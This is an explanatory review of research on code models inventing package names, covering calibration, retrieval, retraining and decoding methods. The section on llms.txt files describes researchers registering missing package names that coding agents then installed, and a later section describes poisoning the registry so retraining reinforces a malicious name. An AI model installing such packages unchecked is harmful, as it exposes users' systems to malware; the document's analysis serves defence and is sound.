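Neither a wrong package name nor the overall error rate proves that a model was overconfident, because even a perfectly calibrated model is sometimes wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 3.63 percent of its package references. A perfectly calibrated model with an average confidence of 96.37 percent would be expected to have that error rate, but so could a badly calibrated model that was completely sure of every name.

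An invented package name that recurs across runs does not necessarily show that the model is overconfident. At a temperature near zero, a model almost always picks the most probable token, even if that token has a probability of only 40 percent and the next most probable has 30 percent. The same name can therefore appear in all ten runs without the model having assigned it a high probability.

The other weakness is that Spracklen and colleagues reran only prompts that had already produced an invented name. To judge calibration, they would also need to know how many real names the model repeats every time. Suppose a model repeats 1,000 names in all ten runs and is almost certain of all of them. It would be only slightly overconfident if 30 of the names were invented, but badly overconfident if 300 were.

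A proper measurement would start with ordinary requests and include every package the model names, real or invented. For each package, the researcher would record the probability of the name's tokens before any temperature adjustment, separately ask the model how likely the package is to exist, and look it up in that day's registry.

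## Supplying package names and documentation through retrieval

If models invent package names because they can't recall the right ones, looking up real names and adding them to the prompt (a form of retrieval) should help. In the larger of two tests, this halved the average rate of invented packages in Python and cut it by two thirds in Ruby and Rust, but raised it by half in JavaScript. Other researchers supplied documentation instead, which helped models with rare functions but often made them worse at common ones.

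### From a request to five statements

Spracklen and colleagues built a retrieval system for Python in five steps:

1. They took the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI and had Llama-2 write five questions that each package could help answer, based on its description.
2. They removed duplicates, which left 65,000 statements of the form "Package [x] could answer questions about [y]".
3. They stored the statements in a vector database, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
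4. For each request, the database returned the five statements closest to it in meaning.
5. Their program added the five statements to the prompt, and the model then recommended packages.

Vector databases often measure closeness by cosine similarity. It is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are unrelated:

similarity(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|)

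Suppose each text is represented by two numbers instead of hundreds. A request to extract tables from PDF files becomes (0.8, 0.6), a statement that `tabula-py` could answer questions about PDF tables becomes (0.6, 0.8), and a statement about a package for sending email becomes (−0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity between two of them is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Compared with the request, the PDF statement scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the email statement scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The PDF statement is therefore added to the prompt, and the model is less likely to recommend `tabula`, which is only the import name.

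Retrieval lowered the rate of invented packages from 16.14 to 12.24 percent for DeepSeek 6.7B and from 26.28 to 13.40 percent for CodeLlama 7B. It helped CodeLlama much more than having the model review its own answers, which had barely helped.

Half the test requests probably suited this database unusually well, because Llama-2 had generated both those requests and the database's statements from descriptions of popular packages. But the database covered less than 4 percent of PyPI, and models were most likely to have learned those packages in training already. For a request that needed an obscure package, the database could only return statements about popular ones.

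### The same method in four languages

Djire and colleagues used a similar system with eight small models, retrieving five entries from the registry of each language. They tried it both on ordinary requests and on requests to install packages that don't exist. These are the average rates of invented packages, with each model weighted equally:

| | Ordinary requests, default | Ordinary requests, retrieval | False-name requests, default | False-name requests, retrieval |
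|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% | 73.3% | 37.7% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% | 76.2% | 57.8% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% | 86.3% | 78.3% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% | 57.1% | 63.3% |

On ordinary requests, the average hallucination rate across all four languages fell from 29.7 to 18.1 percent, the lowest for any method in the study. Without JavaScript, it fell from 31.8 to 12.1 percent. In both studies, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's rate in Python fell by about a quarter.

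Djire and colleagues make two errors in describing these results. In the abstract, they write that retrieval reduced the rate in 18 of 32 combinations of model and language, but their detailed figures show reductions in 24. In 19 of those 24, retrieval had the lowest rate of any method, as they correctly report in the body. They also write that no model got worse in Python, Ruby or Rust, but Mistral 7B's rate in Rust rose from 18.6 to 20.8 percent. That rise may be noise, because Mistral's default rate in Rust varied by several points between runs.

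The larger improvements in Ruby and Rust are consistent with retrieval helping most where there is little training text. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B improved only slightly in Python, but its rate of invented packages in Rust fell from 44.8 to 7.3 percent. However, a model can also lower its rate by copying the five names, whether or not they suit the task. Some of the smallest models had the lowest rates with retrieval. Gemma 1B invented only 2.9 percent of its Rust packages, compared with 28.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and it seems more likely to have copied more than to have chosen better.

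A simple control would be to put five randomly chosen real packages in the prompt. If the rate of invented packages fell just as much, the benefit would come from copying rather than from filling a gap in the model's memory. It would also help to know whether the recommended packages suited the task. Djire and colleagues scored other methods on this, but apparently not retrieval. They also left retrieval out of their test of full programs because their system supplied names only when a model was listing packages.

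Unlike asking the models to review their own answers, retrieval lowered their rates of invented names without making them name far fewer packages. In Ruby, the total number of names fell from 69,072 to 61,260, but the number of real ones rose from about 43,000 to about 54,000. In Python, the number of real names fell by roughly an eighth, mostly because the models named fewer standard-library modules, whose share of all names fell from 7.6 percent to 2.8 percent. The retrieved entries came from PyPI, which doesn't list the standard library, so retrieval may encourage models to recommend a package for a job that Python can do without one.

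When the request contained a false name, retrieval helped a lot in Python, where Gemma 4B's rate fell from 77.2 to 11.4 percent, the lowest in that part of the study. Retrieval also did well in JavaScript, but six of the eight models got worse in Rust. On ordinary requests, retrieval did well in Rust and badly in JavaScript.

### What went wrong in JavaScript

On ordinary requests, retrieval raised the JavaScript rate for every model except Gemma 4B. Djire and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they recommend checking the npm index and the search settings carefully before using such a system. A faulty index would fit the pattern across languages. These are the rates with retrieval:

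| Model | Ruby | Rust | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 3.5% | 2.9% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 7.4% | 5.1% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 3B | 5.7% | 8.1% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 22.3% | 24.6% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 6.9% | 7.3% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.7% | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 20.8% | 19.9% |
| Gemma 4B | 8.7% | 8.6% | 12.0% |

A model that copies retrieved names closely will invent few packages if those names are valid and many if they are not. Gemma 1B, the two Qwen models and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B fit this pattern, with very low invention rates in Ruby and Rust and high ones in JavaScript. Llama and Mistral, which seem to rely less on the retrieved names, had similar rates in Rust and JavaScript. Gemma 4B was the exception, with low rates in every language.

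Valid npm packages could have been counted as invalid if, for example, the index included packages missing from the list used for scoring, or the software dropped the scope from names that start with @.

Another possibility is that the search returned irrelevant packages, because npm is so large and many of its packages do similar things. Those packages still exist, so a model that copied their names would not have invented anything. Irrelevant results could explain the invented names only if they led the model to make up new ones, for example by extending a naming pattern.

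A faulty index is still possible even though retrieval lowered the JavaScript rate for all eight models on requests with false names. Those rates started between 65 and 89 percent, so even a list in which half the names were invalid could have lowered them. With retrieval, Qwen 1.5B had almost the same rate on ordinary requests (47.5 percent) as on requests with false names (46.9 percent), as one would expect if it was mostly copying the same flawed index both times. Anyone with the study's data could check whether the index was faulty by looking up the retrieved npm names in the list used for scoring.

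### Documentation for rare and common functions

The package experiments don't show how often the search found something useful. Jain and colleagues controlled this directly in their tests on CloudAPIBench, where models write calls to Amazon and Microsoft cloud functions. The model first writes a call without help. A program then searches an index of documentation for the function name in that call, adds what it finds to the prompt, and has the model write the call again. The search method, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, so even an invented function name can lead to the right document if it shares words with the real name.

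The type of documentation made a large difference. When StarCoder2-3B always received the entry for the right function, the share of valid calls depended on what the entry contained:

| Added to the prompt | Average tokens added | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.80% |
| Function name | 36 | 52.73% |
| Description | 79 | 53.22% |
| Name and arguments | 53 | 86.82% |
| Description, name and arguments | 95 | 87.14% |
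| Full documentation | 685 | 88.75% |

Most of the improvement came from the list of arguments. The full documentation was 13 times as long and added little more. A model needs only a package's name to install it, so a short list like the one Spracklen and colleagues used could be enough for that. It would probably need documentation as well to write working code with an unfamiliar package.

Real searches don't always find the right entry, so the team also tested a retriever that returned one entry and was right half the time. StarCoder2-3B's share of valid calls rose from 11.61 to 46.07 percent for rare functions but fell from 84.39 to 67.32 percent for common ones. For common functions, the retriever had to be right more than 80 percent of the time to match the model's unaided performance. Returning two or more entries recovered part of the loss, perhaps because a single wrong entry conflicts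 more directly with what the model has learned.

GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, lost the most. With the same retriever, which returned the correct document half the time, its share of valid calls rose from 38.58 to 47.94 percent for rare functions but fell from 93.66 to 54.63 percent for common ones. Its results in all three frequency bands were between 48 and 55 percent, close to the retriever's 50 percent. GPT-4o apparently followed the document in most cases, right or wrong, so it lost most of the advantage it had gained from seeing common functions often in training.

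The same trade-off probably applies to package names. A model that has seen numpy in thousands of programs doesn't need a list of packages for working with arrays, and a bad list could lead it away from the right answer. Retrieval should help most with packages that rarely appear in training data, but the first package database left most of those out.

### Looking things up only when needed

Jain and colleagues reduced the harm by retrieving documentation only when the model seemed to need it. They tried two triggers for retrieval, again with a retriever that was right half the time.

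The first trigger is an index lookup. The program checks whether the function in the model's first attempt exists, and retrieves documentation only if it doesn't. For StarCoder2-3B, this brought the share of valid calls to common functions back up to 85.37 percent, slightly higher than with no documentation. For rare functions, the share was 35.96 percent, about ten percentage points lower than with documentation every time. The lookup misses cases where the model picks a real but unsuitable function, or gives the right function the wrong arguments.

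The second trigger is low confidence, which the team defined as the probability of the least likely token in the function's name. If a model writes `delete_blobs` and gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.40, its confidence is 0.40. An average of 0.78 would hide the doubtful token. The team ignored the arguments because a model can be unsure of them when several values would work. Across several code models, calls with higher confidence were more often valid. StarCoder2-3B did best when documentation was retrieved for calls with confidence below a threshold of about 0.7 to 0.8.

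The team then combined the two triggers, so that either a nonexistent function or a confidence below 0.8 led to a search. This gave GPT-4o its best results in every frequency band:

| GPT-4o | 0–10 occurrences | 11–100 | 101 or more | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid calls without documentation | 38.58% | 78.67% | 93.66% | 66.40% |
| Valid calls with documentation every time | 47.94% | 53.33% | 54.63% | 51.45% |
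| Valid calls with selective retrieval | 55.43% | 82.00% | 94.15% | 74.60% |
| Tasks that triggered a search | 50.56% | 9.33% | 3.41% | – |

Selective retrieval also raised the overall share of valid calls by 7 to 16 percentage points for the four other models in this test. Retrieving documentation every time lowered it for two of them. The triggers led to far more searches for rare functions than for common ones, even though they didn't use the training counts. The models' own probabilities therefore helped indicate which functions had appeared too rarely in their training data.

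Without documentation, GPT-4o got 61 percent of the rare functions wrong, but its confidence was low enough to trigger a search for only 51 percent. So in at least a tenth of the rare tasks, it wrote an invalid call to an existing function with high confidence. The team also chose the confidence threshold on the same 622 tasks it used for the final test, although with a different model.

For package names, a threshold of 0.8 would probably lead to more unnecessary searches, because several packages may suit the same task. An unnecessary search takes time and can bring in misleading text, but it doesn't necessarily cause an error. The index lookup would still catch an invented name that the model generated with high confidence, unless someone had registered it.

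### Agents that can search

Coding agents seem to have taken a different approach from these experiments. *Harness Engineering*, a July 2026 study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that none used a vector database to look up code. Most search a project's files for matching text and read instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`. One, OpenCode, also uses language servers, programs that analyse code and report problems in it. These methods can show an agent which packages a project already uses, but to find a new one, it needs a web search, a registry search or its memory.

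Park compared models working alone with coding agents that could reason at length and search the web. The agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, invented about half as many package names, and their worst answers usually contained one or two invented names instead of two to four. Cursor, which Park had connected to a web search, a tool for breaking tasks into steps and a service that supplies up-to-date documentation, did even better but still invented some names.

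These comparisons are rough. Park ran the agents by hand on only ten tasks, and chose the ten on which the models alone had invented the most names. Some of those models probably did unusually badly by chance, so a second attempt without tools might also have produced fewer invented names. The agents also used different underlying models. Park describes Cursor as checking every package against a live index, but none of its three added tools looked packages up directly in PyPI. A web search can find pages that mention a name even if no such package exists.

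In another of Park's examples, OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent built to search the web at length, wrote a small web application that failed with an error. To fix the error, the agent recommended installing a package that was not on PyPI. Evidently, an agent with search tools won't always use them to check every name.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement Park saw came from looking up package names and how much came from better models or more time to reason. A better test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without a registry search, and record every package it tried to install as well as those in the finished code. It could also compare agents that may search the registry with agents that must search it before each installation.

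### When the documentation contains the wrong name

Retrieval can also supply the wrong name. Some websites publish files called `llms.txt` and `llms-full.txt`, which present the site's documentation in a form that AI agents can read easily. *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (The News International, August 2026) reported that security researchers found 8,265 of these files in a scan of 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 sites, the files mentioned packages or domain names that nobody had registered.

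That is about 2 percent of the domains, but the figure combines packages with web addresses, so the share with a missing package alone may be lower. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* gives the same counts. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, requested `llms.txt` from about 5.2 million sites in July 2026, and most did not have one.

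The researchers registered some of the missing names and offered software that contacted their server when installed. A system at a Fortune 500 company installed it within an hour, and systems at dozens of other organisations followed, according to The News International. Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, were all vulnerable in the researchers' tests. An agent is at risk if it can run installation commands and treats the documentation as reliable.

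The wrong names in these files may have come from abandoned packages, renamed projects or copying errors. A language model could also have written some of them, as with the instruction files that spread `react-codeshift`, but the reports don't establish this. Either way, an agent that installs such a package is following its source accurately rather than misremembering a name, much as GPT-4o did with the wrong documentation in CloudAPIBench. Remembering package names better would help only if the agent trusted its memory over the company's own instructions.

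Searching the registry first would have caught these names while they were unregistered, but once the researchers published packages under them, the same search would have found a match.

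## Retraining models to stop inventing names

Retraining changes the model itself, so the model needs no package list or documentation when it answers a request. In a 2024 test, retraining cut one model's rate of invented packages from 16.14 to 2.66 percent, but the model then solved only half as many coding problems. Two methods from 2026 lowered the rate with much less loss of coding ability, though their developers tested them on fairly small open models, using prompts chosen because they lead to invented names.

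### Training on valid answers

Spracklen and colleagues removed every invented name from the package lists that models wrote in the main experiments, then fine-tuned two models on the 560,000 answers that remained. Each training example paired a request or a piece of code with a list of real packages.

| | DeepSeek 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented packages, original model | 16.14% | 26.28% |
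| Invented packages, fine-tuned | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| Invented packages, fine-tuned with retrieval and self-refinement | 2.40% | 9.32% |
| HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt, original model | 51.4% | 19.6% |
| HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt, fine-tuned | 25.3% | 16.4% |

Fine-tuning took DeepSeek below GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59 percent. Adding the other two remedies gained less than one percentage point for either model.

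The training examples must have come from many models, because a single model gave fewer than 80,000 answers across Python and JavaScript (two package questions for each of about 19,200 requests per language). DeepSeek and CodeLlama may therefore have learned some real names that only stronger models had produced. The test requests may also have been among the training examples, in which case the fine-tuned models had already seen good answers to them.

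The models may have lost coding ability because they were retrained extensively on answers that were all short lists of package names rather than programs.

Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in autocomplete, where a model fills a gap in a file. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder on about 100,000 lines written by programmers. On tests of import lines, the share of exact matches rose from 39.4 to 65.6 percent for the 7B model and from 40.7 to 62.5 percent for the 3B model. About a third of the 7B model's gain came from learning to stop at the end of the line, since cutting the original model's answers to the right length raised its score to 48.8 percent.

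The 7B model also improved on general code-completion tests. But the 3B model's score on filling multi-line gaps fell from 27.1 to 11.0 percent, apparently because it had learned to give short answers. When the team trained the 7B model on import lines alone, the model filled less than 1 percent of the multi-line gaps correctly. Training it on function calls instead left that score at about 25 percent.

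These tests cover names inside a project as well as packages, and a line that differs from the programmer's could still load a real package. So the tests are better evidence about the side effects of narrow training than about package hallucination.

### Adaptive Unlearning

In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen and colleagues tried to remove invented names while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour alone. Their method, Adaptive Unlearning, trains a model on its own answers:

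1. The model writes code for each of 20 requests, then lists the packages that the code requires and those that would be useful for the task. It does this five times per request.
2. A program looks up each package in a fixed copy of the PyPI list.
3. The program marks every token in the answer as part of a valid package name, part of an invented one, or other text.
4. Training raises or lowers the probability of each token according to its mark. The model goes through the same saved answers several times.
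5. Once a request stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it. Each rewording starts from the original request, so that changes don't build up.
6. The model writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

Training works by lowering a number called the loss. Here the loss has three parts:

L = 1.00 × L(valid names) + 1.25 × L(invented names) + 1.00 × L(other text)

The first and third parts are ordinary training losses, each the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives a token. Lowering them makes the model more likely to reproduce the same valid names and surrounding text. In an early version without the third part, coding ability fell sharply and some answers ran on indefinitely.

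The second part makes invented names less likely. Let r be the current probability of the invented text divided by its probability in the original model. The loss, known as negative preference optimization, simplifies to:

L(invented names) = log(1 + rᵝ)

β controls the strength of the effect. At the start r is 1, and as the name becomes less likely, both the loss and the pressure to lower it further fade. With β at 1, the pressure on the name's log-probability is r/(1 + r), which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.09 once the name is a tenth as likely as before. An older method, gradient ascent, applies the same pressure however unlikely the name has become, and can damage the model if it continues too long.

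The first and third parts of the formula have the same form and weight, so it treats valid names like any other text. In effect, the model is trained to reproduce everything it wrote except the invented names, which it learns to avoid.

### Results and settings

The team tested the method on two DeepSeek-Coder models. The larger has 16 billion parameters but uses about 2.4 billion for each token. The table also includes three older methods and two versions of Adaptive Unlearning, each without one part of the loss. The coding score is an average over four sets of short Python problems.

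| | 7B: invented packages | 7B: coding score | 16B: invented packages | 16B: coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.23% | 66.98% | 27.75% | 77.40% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.20% | 66.95% | 13.75% | 77.35% |
| Negative preference optimization | 14.17% | 66.07% | 17.58% | 76.17% |
| Partial model collapse | 11.84% | 51.65% | 16.66% | 67.82% |
| Adaptive Unlearning without suppression | 12.06% | 68.12% | 24.08% | 63.95% |
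| Adaptive Unlearning without reinforcement | 12.42% | 68.70% | 7.11% | 61.97% |
| Full Adaptive Unlearning | 2.56% | 68.57% | 6.13% | 73.17% |

The full method had the lowest rate of invented packages on both models. The 7B model kept its coding ability, while the 16B model lost 4.2 points on average and nearly eight on HumanEval. Spracklen and colleagues suggest that training affects the 16B model less evenly because each token uses only part of the model, but they did not test this.

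Suppression and reinforcement seem to work far better together than separately, at least on the 7B model, but some of the differences between the full method and the two partial versions may be due to the training settings. On the 7B model, the full method used five times the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of either partial version, and its result came from a later saved version. On the 16B model, the version without reinforcement had the highest learning rate and came close to the full method, while the one without suppression had the lowest and barely reduced the rate of invented packages. Gradient ascent deserves more credit than the paper gives it, since it removed two thirds of the 7B model's invented packages without measurably hurting its coding.

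Repeating the saved answers and rewording the requests both appear to reduce invented names. The 7B model's rate was 13.8 percent after one pass through each set of answers, 4.0 percent after 14 passes and 5.7 percent after 20. It was 10.7 percent without rewording (another passage gives 12.7), 3.9 percent with six rewordings and 6.3 percent with ten. The test set was small, so the increases at 20 passes and ten rewordings could be noise.

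That test set consisted of 40 rewordings, two for each of the 20 training requests. It shows whether the improvement survives a change of wording, but not whether it extends to new tasks, because a model could do well by learning which packages belong with those 20 tasks. Spracklen and colleagues had chosen requests that produced many invented names alongside at least one valid one, which is why the original rates were above 20 percent. Some requests even mention a real package, such as `pynamodb`. The results cover only Python and two models from one family, and they come from questions about packages rather than from the code itself.

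### Editing a small part of the model

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* provides a better test of how a model handles new requests. Its method, BOUND, changes only five of a model's weight matrices, the large tables of numbers that transform text.

BOUND measures how much more the model prefers tokens from invented names than tokens from real ones at the start of an answer, then chooses the matrices that most affect this difference. This measure may miss errors later in a name that begins correctly.

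BOUND leaves the chosen matrices as they are and trains a small addition to each, a technique called LoRA. If a matrix W turns an input h into Wh, the edited model computes:

Wh + 2BAh

A and B are narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold about 65,000. The whole edit takes up 731 kilobytes on average, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a fully retrained model.

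The loss again has three parts. The first raises the probability of the real packages in the model's earlier answers, and the second lowers the probability of the invented ones. The third penalises changes to the model's next-token probabilities on the original request and on prompts about the real packages.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on Python requests for which more than half of each model's answers contained an invented package. They trained on 50 requests at a time and tested on hundreds of others. These are the average shares of packages that were invented:

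| Test | Original models | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Package lists, training requests | 44.6% | 9.0% |
| Package lists, new requests | 44.2% | 15.3% |
| Install commands, new requests | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| Code, new requests | 26.2% | 22.8% |

HumanEval scores hardly changed. The benefit shrank as the test became less like the training material, and it was smallest for code, which is what most users ask for. An edit trained on package lists may not affect import lines much, because the model writes them in a different context.

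After full fine-tuning on the same 50 requests, DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented names was 1.9 percent on those requests and 21.4 percent on new ones. Testing Adaptive Unlearning on reworded requests rather than new ones can't rule out this kind of memorisation.

A low rate of invented packages can also mean that a model has stopped naming packages. After editing with ROME, an older method, only about 1 percent of Llama's package lists contained a real package. After full fine-tuning, Llama wrote no usable install commands at all, so it was scored as inventing no packages. After BOUND, the share of lists with at least one real package rose for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama, but fell from 80 to 74 percent for Qwen3 on new requests.

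All three parts of the loss were necessary. Without the part that supports real names, the average rate of invented packages fell to about 3 percent, but only 15 percent of answers contained a real package. Without the part that suppresses invented names, the rate was 56 percent, higher than before editing. This result conflicts with Adaptive Unlearning, where reinforcement alone lowered the rate, and neither paper explains the difference. *PackMonitor* points out that this kind of retraining reduces invented names but does not rule them out.

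### More real names, or safer choices

Retraining could lower the rate of invented names by teaching the model packages it didn't know or by getting it to keep to ones it already knew. A user with a common task would benefit either way, but someone who needs an obscure package would benefit only if the model learned new ones.

Adaptive Unlearning mostly works in the second way by design. It reinforces only names that the model has just produced and the program found on PyPI, so it cannot introduce a package that the model never mentions. It can still make real names that the model rarely gave more common. For one request for a fast web framework, the probabilities of two invented names started high and fell towards zero, while those of two real names, `uvicorn` and `wsgiref`, rose from near zero to near certainty. As the invented names became rarer, the model probably produced the real ones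 more often, and training then reinforced them.

The example also shows the limits of checking only whether a name exists. `wsgiref` is part of Python's standard library and needs no installation. PyPI has an old package of the same name, which is presumably why it counted as valid. Without a list of standard modules, the method would also make the reverse error, training the model not to suggest standard modules that are missing from PyPI.

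BOUND also takes its real names from the model's own answers. Fifty requests can't supply the packages for hundreds of unrelated tasks, yet the rate on new requests fell by about two thirds, so most of that improvement must come from a more general change, such as a stronger preference for familiar names. The share of answers with a real package can't be used to detect this preference, because an answer counts if it includes a single well-known package, even one that doesn't suit the task.

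Retraining may narrow the range of packages a model suggests. Adaptive Unlearning builds on partial model collapse, which deliberately uses the loss of variety that occurs when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. Neither team reports how many different real packages its models named before and after training. A researcher could test what the models learned by picking packages that the original model never names in a hundred attempts and checking whether the retrained model suggests them for suitable tasks.

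Spracklen and colleagues measured how much the model's behaviour had changed by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of the new model P with those of the old model Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence of the retrained model from the original is zero if the two models are identical. If the original model gives an invented name a probability of 0.8 and a real one 0.2, and training changes these to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15.

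For the 7B model, the divergence was 1.42 on package questions and 0.08 on code. The team takes this ratio of about 18 to 1 as evidence that the change was confined to packages. But the divergence on general instructions was 0.99, so the model's behaviour also changed a great deal outside package questions. The three older methods had higher ratios, between about 41 and 60 to 1, so by this measure they were more selective than Adaptive Unlearning. A small divergence on code doesn't guarantee that a model can still program, since partial model collapse lowered the 7B model's coding ability by 15 points with a divergence of only 0.006.

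### Why not teach the whole registry

A developer could train a model on the full list of real packages to teach it any names it lacks. Experiments with general facts suggest that this could make the model's other answers worse.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by how often Google's PaLM 2-S answered them correctly before fine-tuning. The model was much slower to learn answers it had never given than those it already knew, and as it learned the new answers, it got more of its old facts wrong. After long fine-tuning on new facts alone, it correctly answered 56 percent of the questions it had previously known well, compared with 98 percent after fine-tuning on well-known facts. Stopping early avoided most of the damage, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

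The best overall results came from training on facts that the model sometimes got right. This may be partly why a model's own valid answers make good training material, because they include real packages that it names only some of the time.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. When they trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on equal numbers of known and new facts, its accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. Training on known facts alone caused no such drop. Adding a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier answers reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts. BOUND's third loss works on a similar principle.

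When Kaplan and colleagues updated only a model's attention layers, which control how it draws on other parts of the text, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it retained its old ones. So a model can improve at a task without gaining knowledge, which seems to be what happens when retraining makes a model more cautious about package names.

The damage depended on what the new names looked like. Training on facts about invented places with realistic names disrupted what the model knew about real cities, while training on up to a million facts about random identifiers had almost no effect. Package names often share words and prefixes, so teaching a model many new ones could confuse it about related packages. Nobody appears to have tested this.

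Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that training did the most damage when every fact of a given kind was new. The model's attention to the name in the question then weakened. Adding a small amount of familiar material near the end of training largely repaired this. To limit the harm with packages, a developer might therefore mix new names with familiar ones from the same field. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) gives a related explanation, that training on little-known facts makes a model rely on plausible shortcuts, such as naming patterns, instead of its memory.

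*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared training a model on reference texts with training it on its own statements, filtered to those judged probably true from its internal activity. In biographies written by Mistral 7B, 54.9 percent of claims were correct after training on the reference texts and 76.6 percent after training on the model's own statements. Both trained versions made about 10 claims per biography and declined more than a quarter of requests, so saying less does not explain the difference between them. But the original model made 63 claims per biography, about 30 percent of them correct, so saying less may explain part of the improvement over the original. Retrained code models could likewise invent fewer packages partly because they name fewer packages.

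### When somebody registers the name first

Adaptive Unlearning relies on PyPI to decide which names to reinforce. This makes it vulnerable to oracle poisoning, in which somebody corrupts the source that supplies the labels. An attacker only needs to register one of the model's invented names before the developers copy the package list. The program then marks the name as valid, and training makes the model more likely to recommend it.

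The names at greatest risk are those that a model invents most often, because they are easy for an attacker to find and appear repeatedly in the training answers. Rewording the requests teaches the model to give the malicious name in more situations. If the registry later removed the package, the model would still recommend it.

The usual test wouldn't reveal the problem, because Spracklen and colleagues use the same copy of the PyPI list for training and testing. A poisoned name on that list would count as valid in both, so the measured rate of invented packages would fall even as the model became more dangerous.

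BOUND accepts a package only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. This gives some protection against attackers who register invented names. For a model whose data ends in 2023, a name registered in 2025 still counts as invented. The rule doesn't help with malicious packages from before the cutoff, and it trains the model to avoid useful packages first released after it.

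Spracklen and colleagues recommend checking the list for malicious registrations before training. They warned in 2025 that attackers can write convincing documentation and set up a matching code repository, so a glance at each package's page isn't enough. Churilov found that somebody had later registered about 1 percent of the names he checked, so an audit might find few malicious packages, but missing one would be enough to train a model to recommend malware. Developers could also leave doubtful names out of training. With Adaptive Unlearning, they would have to exclude the tokens in those names from all three parts of the loss, because marking them as "other text" would reinforce them as strongly as marking them valid.

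## Constraining decoding and checking names against the registry

If the software running a model lets it write only names from PyPI's list after `pip install`, the model can't invent a package there. In tests on five open models, this lowered the rate of invented packages to zero. Less restrictive changes to how the software picks tokens had small or inconsistent effects. None of these methods changes the model's weights or shows whether an existing package is suitable or safe.

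### Temperature

A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The software divides each logit z by the temperature T and turns the results into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

In the earlier OpenTelemetry example, `sdk` had a probability of 0.6 and `auto` 0.3. Suppose `api` had the remaining 0.1 and the temperature was 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the most likely token but never changes the order. If `auto` had been the most likely token, a lower temperature would have made the mistake more common.

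In the 2024 tests by Spracklen and colleagues, the OpenAI models invented only slightly more Python packages at a temperature of 1 than at 0. The rate rose steeply between 1 and 2, OpenAI's maximum, reaching 8.9 percent for GPT-4 Turbo and 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5. The open models allowed temperatures up to 5, and at the highest settings they named more invented packages than real ones. Most models run at 0.7 to 1 by default, so lowering the temperature would have made little difference for users of those OpenAI models.

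Small models may gain more from a lower temperature. Djire and colleagues compared a temperature of 1 with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and is the limit as the temperature approaches zero. The average rate fell from 30.7 to 25.3 percent, excluding two models whose greedy results look like copies of their default ones. The rate halved for Qwen 1.5B, from 46.9 to 23.3 percent, but rose for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, from 38.9 to 51.7 percent. Apparently the DeepSeek model often ranked a wrong token first, and random sampling had sometimes picked a correct one instead.

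### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Three common settings remove improbable tokens before the model samples each token. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p drops any token whose probability is less than a chosen fraction of the most probable token's.

Spracklen and colleagues tried three values each for top-k (5, 10 and 15), top-p (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) and min-p (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), as well as one combination. They could change only top-p on OpenAI's service. Across the four models, the rate of invented packages rose by 1.16 percent on average.

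This suggests, as the repeated names do, that the model often ranks wrong tokens at or near the top. In the example above, `auto` would remain under all the top-k and min-p settings. A top-p of 0.4 would leave only `sdk`, but that amounts to greedy decoding, which wouldn't help when the wrong token ranks first.

The test shows little if the team kept the near-zero temperature it used for its main package questions. At that temperature, the most likely token gets nearly all the probability, so removing the others could hardly change the output.

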